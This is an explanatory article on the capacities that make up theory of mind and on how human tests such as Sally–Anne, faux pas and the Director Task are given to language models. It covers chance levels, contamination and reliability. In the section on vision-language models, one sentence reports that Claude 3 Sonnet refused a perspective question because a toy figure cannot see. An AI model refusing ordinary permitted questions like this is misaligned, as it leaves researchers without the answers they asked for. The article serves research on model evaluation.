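# Component Capacities of Theory of Mind and How to Test Language Models on Each

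## What theory of mind is, and how a human test is given to a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain or predict what they do. For example, someone who sees a neighbour patting every pocket at a locked front door infers that the neighbour wants to get in and doesn't know where the keys are. Psychologists have tested this ability for almost fifty years, mainly in children, autistic people and apes. In the 2020s, researchers began giving the same tests to large language models, the programs that take in and produce text in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

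The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They thought purpose was the state people attribute most widely, followed closely by knowing, believing, guessing, doubting and pretending. They wanted to establish first whether the chimpanzee attributed mental states at all, and left for later whether its attributions were accurate or complete.

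The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to get bananas that were out of reach. The trainer froze the tape near its end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution (the actor stepping onto a box, for instance), and left the room so as not to give away the answer. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Guessing would produce about 12 correct choices, which is called the chance level, and a score means little unless it is compared with that level.

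Premack and Woodruff did not think Sarah's 21 correct choices proved that she understood what the actor wanted. They could rule out that she had matched objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, because the same objects appeared in every scene. But this first experiment could not rule out that she had recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, without considering what the actor wanted. This concern is stronger for language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text, including stories, to predict how a sequence continues.

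### Separating what a character thinks from what is true

Several commentators on the chimpanzee paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a more basic gap. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives an example. A person who knows that there is chocolate in a basket can correctly predict that someone searching for food will look in the basket, simply because the chocolate is there, without thinking about anybody's mind. As long as a character's beliefs are true, a respondent can answer correctly by reporting the facts and ignoring the character.

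So the test needs a character with a false belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built one for children in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used their puppet-play method with autistic children. In the simplified version that became standard, Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. The answer shows whether the child is going by Sally's belief ("the basket") or by the facts ("the box").

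A respondent might answer one story correctly just by naming the first place mentioned, so researchers add a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character's belief is correct. If Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the chocolate, the right answer changes to the box.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that researchers mean different things when they write that a model "has" theory of mind. Some mean that it gives the answers people give, and others mean that it reaches them by the same computation. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, and it would pass without anyone having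 to conclude that it recognises itself. Story tests likewise measure answers, and how much anyone can infer about the process behind them depends on how many shortcuts the test design has ruled out.

### Six capacities

Spotting a mistaken belief is only one of the things people do when they read each other. Psychologists have tests for at least six capacities:

- Perspective-taking is working out what another person can see, and how it looks from where that person stands.
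- False-belief reasoning is predicting what someone will think or do when they are mistaken about the facts.
- Second-order belief reasoning is working out what one person thinks another person thinks.
- Intent inference is working out what someone is trying to do, or is hinting that somebody else should do.
- Faux pas detection is noticing that a speaker has said something awkward or hurtful without realising it.
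- Irony comprehension is recognising that a speaker means something other than the words say, usually the opposite.

Some lists of capacities are longer. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) sorts model tests into seven categories, two of which are emotions and desires. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, built from 46 different tasks. Researchers also disagree about whether the six capacities are separate abilities or one ability under six names.

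### From a puppet show to a prompt

A child can watch puppets act out the Sally and Anne story, while a language model is usually given the same events as a vignette, a short written story followed by questions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the model produces an answer. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The choice is normally partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives more or less the same answer. At higher settings two runs can differ.

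The answer may be a choice from options or free text. Tong and colleagues gave four options, one of them correct, so the chance level was 25 per cent. They set the temperature to 0. Models can favour an option because of its position in the list, so they asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and averaged the results. Free text is closer to what a psychologist gets from a patient, but somebody has to mark it. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, used a script to give three tests from autism research to two OpenAI models, ten times in each condition, and two raters marked the replies using the manuals for human patients.

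A yes-or-no question has a chance level of 50 per cent, even if the respondent is allowed to write a paragraph, whereas free explanations have no obvious chance level. The 50 per cent figure can mislead when a respondent has a response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the story says. If the right answer is "no" in every story, a respondent who always says "no" scores 100 per cent.

Each repeated run needs a new session because earlier questions and answers in a chat remain in the model's input and can affect later replies. Researchers commonly treat each session as one participant. For example, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 model runs with 251 people in two economic games. This convention is convenient for statistical analysis, but sessions of one model given the same prompts differ only because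 of random sampling, while people differ in age, schooling and patience. A narrow spread across sessions therefore shows only that the model is consistent.

Converting a test to text can also change the task. The people in that experiment had three or four seconds for each choice, a time limit with no equivalent in a written prompt. For the models, Sohail and colleagues replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z, because models show a bias in the ordinary game.

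### What a score has to be read against

In a vignette from the adult faux pas test, reproduced by Holl-Etten and colleagues, Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her and has invited her friend Sarah. The day before the party, Sarah spills coffee on a new dress in front of Helen and exclaims that she was going to wear it to Helen's party. Several of the test questions are about mental states, including whether anyone said something awkward, why they said it, and whether Sarah remembered that the party was a surprise. Two more, about what got spilled on the dress and who the party was for, are control questions, which cover the facts of the story and can be answered without attributing mental states. A respondent who gets the control questions wrong has not followed the story, so a wrong answer about Sarah's memory is then poor evidence of a missing theory of mind.

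Control questions matter because even a simple story requires abilities besides theory of mind. Bloom and German note that in the Sally–Anne task, the child has to follow two characters, remember both hiding places and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look.

A different problem with easy tests is that scores can be at ceiling, meaning so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between those who take it. Tong and colleagues found this in many of the older task types, where their 22 models' average accuracy on each question clustered between 90 and 100 per cent.

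Whether 80 per cent is a good score depends on how well people do on the same test. A human baseline is the score of human participants, ideally on the same items and under the same marking rules. Holl-Etten and colleagues took their baseline from earlier studies of neurotypical and autistic people. This is cheaper than recruiting new participants, but the people in those studies did not take the test under the same conditions as the models.

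Contamination, the last of these problems, is the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training text. It barely arises with children. Hundreds of articles and chapters discuss the false-belief task, so a model could complete the Sally–Anne story much as a person completes a proverb. Hu and colleagues describe a second route, which they call "training away", in which new items that researchers submit to closed models can become training material when companies update those models. The usual remedy is to write new stories. Holl-Etten and colleagues also tested in German because the models had probably been trained on these tests in English. That seems to offer little protection, since a translation keeps the plot and a model trained on many languages may well apply what it learned from the English version.

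### A worked example

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) took most of these precautions in one study, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which centers on a battery of five tests.

| Test | What the respondent has to do | Stories | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Say where a character will look for an object | 4 adapted, 3 new | Right or wrong |
| Irony | Say whether a speaker believed their own remark | 12 adapted | Right or wrong |
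| Faux pas | Say whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful | 10 published, 5 new | Right only if the answer is "no" |
| Hinting task | Explain what a remark means and what action the speaker is after | 10 published, 6 new | Right only if both parts are there |
| Strange stories | Explain why a character says or does something not literally true | 8 published, 4 new | 0, 1 or 2 points, by how fully the answer explains it and whether it refers to mental states |

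The hinting task tests intent inference. The strange stories mix lies, misdirection and misunderstandings with some second-order belief, so the battery has no separate score for second-order belief. It also has no test of perspective-taking.

Strachan and colleagues gave each model five tests, with 15 independent sessions per test, for a total of 75 sessions per model. In each session, they presented all the stories of one test in the same chat, one after another. About fifty people took each test online, 250 in all, reading the same stories and typing their answers into a box. Across the whole project, the team excluded thirteen participants whose answers did not address the questions or looked as if a language model had written them.

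Five experimenters marked the answers by the rules for human respondents, with two changes. The published rules for the faux pas test require four correct answers per story, but Strachan and colleagues counted only the last, on what the speaker knew. They did this because several people had answered "no" to the first question, apparently because they were reluctant to blame someone who had merely forgotten. On the hinting task, they left out the follow-up prompt that a struggling patient would normally get, which makes the marking stricter. Each experimenter marked one test in full and a fifth of another. They agreed more than 95 per cent of the time on the answers that two of them marked, and settled disagreements as a group.

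To check for contamination, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories for every test except irony, whose items were not openly available. The new stories follow the logic of the published ones but change the names, places and objects. If a model did clearly worse on the new stories, its success on the old ones probably came from memory. They concede that this check is weaker for false belief and faux pas, where the stories are so similar in structure that a model could exploit the pattern without having memorised any one text. The order of presentation also weakens the check, because the old stories always came first and were still in the model's chat when it reached the new ones.

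Their true-belief control also has a gap. The second character moves a different object and leaves the first one alone, so the original hiding place is the right answer in both versions. The control can therefore detect a respondent who always names the last place mentioned, but not one who always names the original hiding place.

The study's total of 1,907 human participants includes those in two follow-up experiments. In one, 757 people answered questions about altered false-belief stories, in which, for example, the container was transparent. In the other, 900 people each read a single story in one of three versions. In one story, Amanda meets Michael, who was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school, at a school reunion. The versions are the same until Amanda speaks, when she either says she hopes the awkward poet from her class will not turn up, asks where the bar is, or asks Michael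 whether he still writes poetry. A vignette and its matched variants, which differ only in the feature under test, form an item family. Here the feature is whether Amanda seems to know whom she is talking to. A respondent who habitually answers that she did not know will be right about the first version and wrong about the third. The models got each version in its own chat, 15 times.

Strachan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-Chat, collecting all of the models' answers between April and November 2023. By January 2026, Tong and colleagues were classing the Llama-2 series with the early models in a comparison that ran up to GPT-5.1. The scores that Strachan and colleagues report for each capacity therefore describe old models. Their test design is still usable, but their stories may not be, because the team put every item, old and new, in a public repository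 with the marked answers, and a model trained since then may have seen them all.

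## Whether theory of mind divides into separate capacities

If the six capacities are a single ability, a researcher can measure it with whichever test is most convenient, but if they are separate, a respondent who does well on false-belief stories may still miss irony. Psychologists have investigated this by studying the order in which children pass tests, people with brain injuries or hearing loss, and correlations between test scores. All of this evidence comes from people, and language models might pass the tests in a different order.

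### The order in which children pass tests

In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu gave seven short tasks to 75 children aged from just under three to six and a half. Five of the tasks formed a scale.

| Task | What the child has to understand | Children who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | Two people can want different things | 95% |
| Diverse beliefs | Two people can believe different things | 84% |
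| Knowledge access | Someone who has not looked in a box does not know what it holds | 73% |
| False belief | Someone who has not looked in a familiar box can be wrong about what it holds | 59% |
| Hidden emotion | Someone can feel one thing and show another | 32% |

Children who passed one task had usually passed all the easier ones. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer version of the scale with sarcasm as a sixth step. By its rough estimates, children begin to explain false beliefs between four and six, often still fail second-order tests between seven and nine, and may not understand sarcasm until eleven or twelve.

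A single ability would produce this pattern too, even though it looks like a series of separate acquisitions. Children who can do long division can nearly always add, but that doesn't show that the two skills are unrelated. The false-belief task also requires more than the knowledge-access task, because the child has to recognize that the other person doesn't know something and also work out what that person wrongly thinks.

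A change in the order of the tasks would be better evidence of separate capacities. In 2006, Wellman and a different group of colleagues found that children in Beijing tended to pass knowledge access before diverse beliefs, reversing the earlier order. If the tasks differed only in difficulty, their order should not change. However, these two tasks were next to each other in the order, and hidden emotion remained the hardest.

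### Beliefs and feelings

Tests can also be sorted by the mental state they cover. In 2020 Cindy Beaudoin and colleagues used seven categories for tests of young children: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what someone sees or hears), knowledge, beliefs and non-literal communication. These categories don't correspond exactly to the six capacities. First-order and second-order belief share a category, and faux pas, which involves both a belief and a feeling, has none of its own. The scheme only classifies tests, so it can't show that each category reflects a separate ability. Studies also cover the categories very unevenly. Martín and colleagues report that 75.5 per cent of the 830 studies in the review included a belief task and only 4.3 per cent measured intentions.

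Brain damage that impairs one ability and spares another would be more direct evidence that the two are separate. In 2005 Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues tested patients with damage in different parts of the brain on second-order false belief, irony and faux pas. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, did worse than healthy people on irony and faux pas but did not differ significantly from them on second-order false belief. Shamay-Tsoory proposed that reasoning about feelings (affective theory of mind) can fail while reasoning about beliefs (cognitive theory of mind) survives.

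Many researchers now classify tests this way. For example, *What Do You Have in Mind* (Eddy, 2019) lists the Sally–Anne and hinting tasks as tests of thoughts and intentions, and the faux pas test as a test of both thoughts and feelings. But the 2005 result could also be due to a mild general impairment, which would show up first on irony and faux pas if those are harder for these patients. Ruling this out requires patients with the opposite pattern, who fail tests of beliefs but do well on tests of feelings.

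The wider literature on brain injury is less consistent. Bivona, Formisano and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Mind after Severe Acquired Brain Injury*, reviewed 32 studies to see whether poor theory of mind goes with poor executive function (planning, working memory and self-control) or with emotional disturbance. Some studies found a link with executive function, some found one with emotional disturbance, and others tested for one of these links and didn't find it. Many of the studies did not account for how severe each patient's injury was, which makes their results hard to compare.

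Comparing deaf and hearing children provides evidence that doesn't depend on brain damage. Between 90 and 95 per cent of deaf children are born into hearing families, who often know little sign language at first, so many have less early conversation about what people think. In the review by Martín and colleagues, hearing participants outperformed deaf ones in 57 of 88 papers, but 6 of the 10 studies that tested emotion recognition found no difference. This fits a split between understanding beliefs and understanding feelings, though the support is weaker because it is doubtful that recognising an emotion in a face requires an inference about someone's mind.

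### Correlations between tests

If all the tests measure one ability, people who do well on one should do well on the others. Psychologists measure this with the correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when plotting one set against the other gives a rising straight line.

Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave preschoolers, school-aged children and adults a varied set of theory of mind tests and found almost no relation between the tests at any age. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* (Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng, 2024) reports that the adult correlations in that study ranged from −0.115 to 0.125. It also cites a 2017 study by Hayward and Homer, who tested 107 children aged 7 to 13 and found a correlation of 0.06 between second-order false belief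 and the strange stories. However, many of the children had trouble following the strange stories, and Hayward and Homer had to drop some items.

Other studies found more coherence among the tests. Osterhaus and colleagues (2016), whose study Montgomery and colleagues also describe, tested 466 children in grades 2 to 4. They used factor analysis to look for tests whose scores rise and fall together, and found three groups. The first contained higher-order false belief, the strange stories and the eyes test, in which people choose a word for the mental state shown in a photograph of someone's eyes. The second measured reasoning about ambiguity, and the third measured recognition of breaches of social norms. *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2016) found a common factor behind the strange stories and a set of silent film clips, and children's relative scores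 on that factor were stable over a month.

The choice of tests and children explains part of the disagreement. Devine and Hughes used two tests, whereas Warnell and Redcay deliberately chose tests that differed in format and content. Devine and Hughes also tested 460 children aged 7 to 13. Across that range, older children tend to do better at everything, which makes unrelated skills correlate unless the analysis adjusts for age.

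Montgomery and colleagues avoided the age problem by testing 207 American undergraduates, whose average age was 19. Each student took the strange stories, a higher-order false-belief test, the eyes test, a test with animated triangles whose movements suggest intentions, and a four-item questionnaire about how well they see other people's points of view. Correlations between the measures ranged from −0.03 to 0.27. The highest was between the strange stories and higher-order false belief, and controlling for vocabulary, executive function and family background lowered it only to 0.26. Montgomery and colleagues concluded that theory of mind is not a single ability, although these two tests and the triangles seem to share something. They recommend analysing the tests separately instead of combining the scores.

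The eyes test is a weak basis for conclusions about separate capacities. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, report that its correlation with the strange stories test averages only 0.089 across 27 samples. However, this low correlation may only mean that the eyes test measures something else, such as emotion recognition. François Quesque and Yves Rossetti argue that a test of theory of mind must require people to represent a mental state and distinguish it from their own. Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, checked 27 tests against these criteria. The eyes test failed both, while the hinting, faux pas and strange stories tests passed both. Hayward and Homer's correlation of 0.06 is harder to explain this way because neither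 of their tests relies on reading faces.

### What unreliable tests do to a correlation

A weak correlation can also come from tests that measure badly. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated or split in half. In classical test theory it is the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, with the rest being error. Error in one test has nothing to do with error in the other, so it dilutes the relationship between them:

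observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.7 and the tests used to measure them have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The observed correlation will be about 0.38, which is 0.7 multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (about 0.55). Even if both tests measured the same ability, their scores would correlate at only about 0.55.

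Reliabilities this low are normal in the field. Tsui and colleagues pooled results from 90 studies and found that, in people without a psychiatric diagnosis, internal consistency (how well a test's items agree with each other) was 0.55 for the hinting task, 0.65 for the eyes test and 0.89 for the faux pas test. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. The hinting task reached 0.71 in people with schizophrenia, probably because fewer of them get nearly everything right. When most people do, the small differences between their scores are largely luck. In one study of undergraduates that Tsui and colleagues cite, a fifth of the participants scored at ceiling on the hinting task.

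We can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root in the formula. Here are the estimates for five pairs of tests, using the correlations and reliabilities that Montgomery and colleagues report.

| Pair of tests | Observed r | Reliabilities | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange stories and higher-order false belief | 0.27 | 0.48 and 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Strange stories and animated triangles | 0.18 | 0.48 and 0.64 | 0.32 |
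| Higher-order false belief and animated triangles | 0.19 | 0.69 and 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Higher-order false belief and eyes test | 0.11 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Strange stories and eyes test | 0.08 | 0.48 and 0.31 | 0.21 |

The corrected values are about one and a half to two and a half times as large, but still far below 1. With about 195 students, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the highest corrected value runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.69, and even the upper end is below the 1 expected if the tests measured a single shared ability. Among Warnell and Redcay's adults, the two most closely related tests correlated at 0.125, which would rise only to 0.25 if both had a reliability of just 0.5. So unreliability makes the tests look less related than they are, but it probably doesn't fully explain the low correlations.

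The correction may even be too large. A person might consistently understand the jokes in the strange stories but miss the lies. That pattern lowers internal consistency, although it isn't random error. In the figures from Tsui and colleagues, the eyes test has an internal consistency of 0.65 in people without a diagnosis, but their scores on two occasions correlate at 0.71.

Even with better tests, weak correlations would not show that the capacities are separate, because correlations only reveal abilities in which people differ. Nearly every adult can count, so counting explains almost none of the variation in adults' algebra and statistics marks, even though both subjects depend on it. Some psychologists think the basic concepts of belief and desire are like counting in this way, because practically everyone has them by the end of childhood. If so, adults' scores on different theory of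 mind tests could barely correlate even if all the tests depended on one core ability.

### Capacities that contain other capacities

Some capacities are partly made up of others, although the correlation studies treat the tests as if they were all on the same level. In the faux pas story about Helen's surprise party, the respondent has to recognise a belief (Sarah has forgotten the party is a secret), a feeling (Helen may be upset) and a social norm (guests are not supposed to give such a secret away). Trognon, Koïdé and colleagues (2026) therefore call faux pas a hybrid in *A multidimensional normative framework for fine-grained social cognition assessment with the BCS*. In the French test battery they analysed, they give separate scores for noticing the faux pas, identifying who committed it, recognising that it was unintentional and understanding how the other person feels. With only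 a total score, a clinician couldn't distinguish a patient who overlooks the speaker's ignorance from one who overlooks the other person's hurt.

Understanding irony may require a second-order attribution. A liar and an ironic speaker both say something they know to be false, but the liar wants the listener to believe it, while the ironic speaker expects the listener to realise that it isn't meant. Telling them apart means working out what the speaker thinks the listener will think. In easy cases, though, a respondent may only need to notice that the words clash with the facts.

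| Capacity | Which other capacities it draws on | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | None of the other five | Spatial reasoning |
| False belief | Usually perspective-taking, because the belief depends on what the character saw | Memory for what changed and when |
| Second-order belief | False belief, and usually perspective-taking | Keeping one belief nested inside another |
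| Intent inference | Sometimes false belief, if the person is acting on a mistake | Knowledge of common goals and polite ways of asking |
| Faux pas | False belief or ignorance, and intent inference to see that the offence was accidental | The listener's feelings and a social norm |
| Irony | Intent inference, and possibly second-order belief | Knowledge of the facts and of the speaker's attitude |

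Because of these dependencies, a correlation between false-belief and faux pas scores may come entirely from the part the two tasks share. The dependencies also help in spotting shortcuts. A respondent who fails simple false-belief stories but passes second-order ones is probably using one, since the harder task contains the easier one.

### Whether implied meaning belongs to theory of mind

Where irony and hinting belong in the table depends on an unresolved dispute over whether pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means in context, is part of theory of mind. Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, trace the dispute to the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished what a sentence means from what the speaker intends to communicate. If understanding a speaker means recognising an intention, pragmatics looks like a branch of theory of mind. Dan Sperber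 and Deirdre Wilson argued in 2002 that it is one. Others see it as a separate skill that only sometimes uses theory of mind.

The evidence that understanding implied meaning is a separate skill from theory of mind is mostly behavioural. Recent studies of autistic people suggest that vocabulary and other language skills explain much of their difficulty with implied meaning, and some researchers conclude that these tasks don't require theory of mind. In children between three and about nine, the ability to tell sincere, ironic and deceitful remarks apart seems fairly independent of theory of mind. Practice in conversation may itself help children to understand minds. Brain imaging gives more support to the opposing view, because regions involved in theory of mind are also active when people work out implied meanings, for example that someone who ate "some" of the biscuits did not eat all of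 them. However, the two brain networks only partly overlap.

Bambini and Lecce conclude that the relationship varies with age, the people tested and the task. Metaphor, for instance, depends heavily on vocabulary, and its link with theory of mind weakens as children approach the age of ten, while irony is a more social use of language. In the collection that Bambini and Lecce introduce, Napoleon Katsos and Mikhail Kissine argue that whether people think about the speaker's mind at all depends on the situation. Their position seems the most plausible because it is compatible with both the behavioural and the imaging results.

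The label "irony" or "hint" doesn't show whether a test item measures theory of mind. The item has to be written so that the answer depends on what the speaker knows or wants. If a woman looks out at a storm and says "lovely weather", a respondent can detect the irony by comparing her words with the weather. If she is in a windowless room and has just read yesterday's forecast, the same words are an honest mistake, and the respondent has to consider what she knows to distinguish the mistake from irony.

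## Perspective-taking: working out what another person sees

Psychologists divide perspective-taking into two levels. Level 1 is judging whether someone else can see an object, such as a cup behind a screen. Level 2 is judging how an object looks from someone else's position. For example, a 6 on a page looks like a 9 to the person across the table.

### When children reach each level

Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder showed children a model of three mountains and asked how it would look to an observer on another side. According to *Picturing perspectives*, children made many errors on this task up to the age of nine or ten, and often picked their own view. Psychologists call picking one's own view an egocentric error.

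The mountains task requires a lot of spatial reasoning, and children pass simpler tests much earlier. John Flavell and colleagues used a card with a dog on one side and a cat on the other. *The eyes know it* describes a procedure in which the child names both animals, then the experimenter holds the card upright between them and asks the child what each person can see. Children as young as three can answer correctly, according to *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*. Level 1 perspective-taking may appear even earlier in children's behavior. *Neural correlates involved in perspective-taking in early childhood* describes a study in which an adult searched for an object that only the child could see. The 24-month-olds took this into account when they helped, but the 18-month-olds did not.

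The classic level-2 test uses a drawing of a turtle, placed on a table between the child and the experimenter so that it looks upright to one and upside down to the other. Children start to work out correctly how the turtle looks to the experimenter at around four, according to *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* gives a similar age, between four and five, and puts level 1 a couple of years earlier.

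The card and turtle tasks each have only two possible answers, so a child can be right every time just by giving the opposite of her own view. The three mountains task has many possible views, which may be one reason children pass it so much later.

### The Director Task

People can know what someone else sees without using that knowledge. The Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000, tests whether they use it. Two people sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, and one, the director, tells the other which objects to move. Some slots have a back that blocks the director's view. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) recounts an episode in which the director asked for the tape, meaning a cassette that both people could see. The participant looked first at a roll of adhesive tape in a slot hidden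 from the director, and reached for it.

Other versions use size. In an example from *Role-Play Experience Facilitates Reading the Mind of Individuals with Different Perception*, a shelf holds three cups and the smallest is hidden from the director. When the director asks for the small cup, the right choice is the middle-sized one.

Adults make egocentric errors on this task surprisingly often. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects human results for comparison with models. In a 2004 study, adults reached for the hidden object 24 per cent of the time, and children of about six 52 per cent. In a 2010 computer version, adults were about 44 percentage points less accurate at choosing the object than at judging what the director could see. For children aged seven to nine, the gap was 72 points.

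*Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* lists several ways Keysar and colleagues tried to make the director's ignorance more obvious. In some versions, listeners hid the competing object in an opaque bag themselves or swapped roles with the director during practice. In another, the director had a false belief about what was hidden. None of these changes made listeners better at using the director's perspective.

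Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017), in *Error rate on the director's task*, found that adults made more errors when they had to infer a perspective than when they followed a rule, so forgetting which slots are out of bounds does not fully explain the errors. But the adults made no more errors when judging how an object looked to the director (level 2) than when judging whether the director could see it (level 1).

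Choosing the hidden object may also not always be an error, because people can talk about things they can't currently see, as Paula Rubio-Fernández pointed out in 2017. Keysar's procedure dealt with this by making clear that only objects both people could see were part of the game. Versions for language models sometimes leave this out, and the omission matters a great deal.

### Attention as an alternative explanation

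People may also register what others see without being asked to. In 2010, Dana Samson and colleagues showed adults a picture of a room with discs on the walls and a human figure facing one wall. Participants judged how many discs they themselves could see. They were slower when the figure could see a different number, as if they were also counting the discs visible to the figure.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that effects like this may come from "submentalising", in which general processes such as attention give the same results as mind-reading. *Spontaneous Perspective Taking in Humans?* explains how attention could do this. A figure facing left draws the viewer's attention to the left. Counting is quick if all the discs are there, but slower if some are on the right, because attention has to move back. The delays would be the same even if the viewer never worked out what the figure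 could see.

Replacing the figure with an arrow is one way to separate the two explanations. Westra, Terrizzi and colleagues explain in *Beyond avatars and arrows* (2021) that an arrow should trigger processes that respond to direction, but not a mechanism for taking perspectives. Idalmis Santiesteban and colleagues tried this replacement in 2014 and found the same kind of delay. In *I Don't See It Your Way* (2018), Langton used photographs and then real people, and found the effect even when barriers stopped the people from seeing the dots.

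Other results favour perspective-taking. *Implicit Mentalising during Level-1 Visual Perspective-Taking Indicated by Dissociation with Attention Orienting* reports that changing the figure's stance changed how strongly it drew attention but did not change the perspective effect. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* raises the possibility that the delay instead reflects the effort of switching between perspectives when a test mixes both kinds of question. Langton's result seems the hardest to reconcile with automatic perspective-taking, because a barrier changes what the person can see without changing the direction of gaze.

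This dispute is about fast, involuntary effects, and nobody doubts that people can say what others see when asked. But it also matters for the design of level-1 tests. If nothing in a picture blocks the figure's view, a respondent can answer correctly just by noticing which way the figure is facing. A good test therefore needs scenes in which the figure faces an object but can't see it.

### From written stories to pictures

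A vignette can simply state who saw what. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, contrast a story stating that Elsa saw the cat with a real scene, where an observer has to infer this from where her eyes are pointing and whether anything is in the way. Many written tests therefore skip this step and measure only what a model infers once it is told what someone saw.

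Some written tests use "perspective" in a wider sense. In *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 48 Chinese students and 12 models stories about one person helping another. The students rated the gratitude 0.76 points higher when they read from the side of the person helped than from the helper's. The models' ratings differed between the two roles by only 0.05 to 0.73 points, and 11 of the 12 fell credibly short of the human difference. The test measures how much a judgement shifts with the reader's role, and it doesn't require anyone to work out a line of sight.

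Researchers test levels 1 and 2 more directly with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through intermediate steps before answering. In their Director Task, the model saw a four-by-four grid and had to name the cell containing the object the director wanted.

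Prunty and colleagues compared trials with and without a hidden object that also fitted the request. When the request gave a position from the director's point of view, such as "topmost", the hidden object lowered o3's accuracy from 97 to 37 per cent, o4-mini's from 66 to 17 and GPT-4o's from 45 to 13. The instructions explained that a dark background marked the cells the director couldn't see. A model could therefore have passed by skipping the dark cells, without considering anyone's view, but these models mostly failed to do so. When the researchers presented the grids as text, accuracy was higher but the pattern was similar, so trouble reading images explains only part of the failure.

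Their other test, the Rotating Figure Task, shows a person in a room from above, with a number or letter on the floor. The models had trouble telling which way the person was facing, so the researchers added an arrow. In the hardest version, one symbol is to the person's left and another is to the right, and the model has to say how one of them looks to the person. When the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, accuracy was 75 to 80 per cent. When the person faced roughly the opposite way, it was 2 per cent for the two GPT-4o models and about 30 per cent for o3 and o4-mini.

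On the simpler level-2 questions, the reasoning models did best when the person faced the same way as the viewer or exactly the opposite way, and did worse at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues suspect the models use a simple rule, such as swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9. A model can pass the turtle test with the same shortcut. Adults are accurate at all angles, but take longer on level-2 questions as the angle grows.

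Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, photographed 144 scenes, each with one LEGO figure and one object. They varied where the object stood, whether the figure faced it, and whether they took the photo from the side or from above. They asked nine models seven questions about every scene. Most models answered the three control questions, about what was in the picture, almost perfectly, but the other four questions were harder. The chance levels below are based on how often each answer was correct.

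| Question | Chance | GPT-4o | Other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which compass direction is the object from the figure? | 34% | 99% | 80–97% |
| In which compass direction is the figure facing? | 29% | 73% | 30–65% |
| Does the figure see the object? (level 1) | 50% | 88% | 39–59% |
| Is the object in front of, behind, left or right of the figure? (level 2) | 32% | 59% | 20–40% |

GPT-4o was the only model clearly above chance on both levels. Some of the other models' scores reflect something besides perspective-taking. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, rejected the level-1 question in many scenes on the grounds that a toy figure cannot see.

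These scenes had no barriers, so the level-1 answer follows from where the object is and which way the figure is facing. When Góral and colleagues told the models which way the figure was facing, the models' scores barely improved. This suggests that the models also failed to combine the two facts. However, the researchers limited answers to 128 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

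### FlipSet and its answer key

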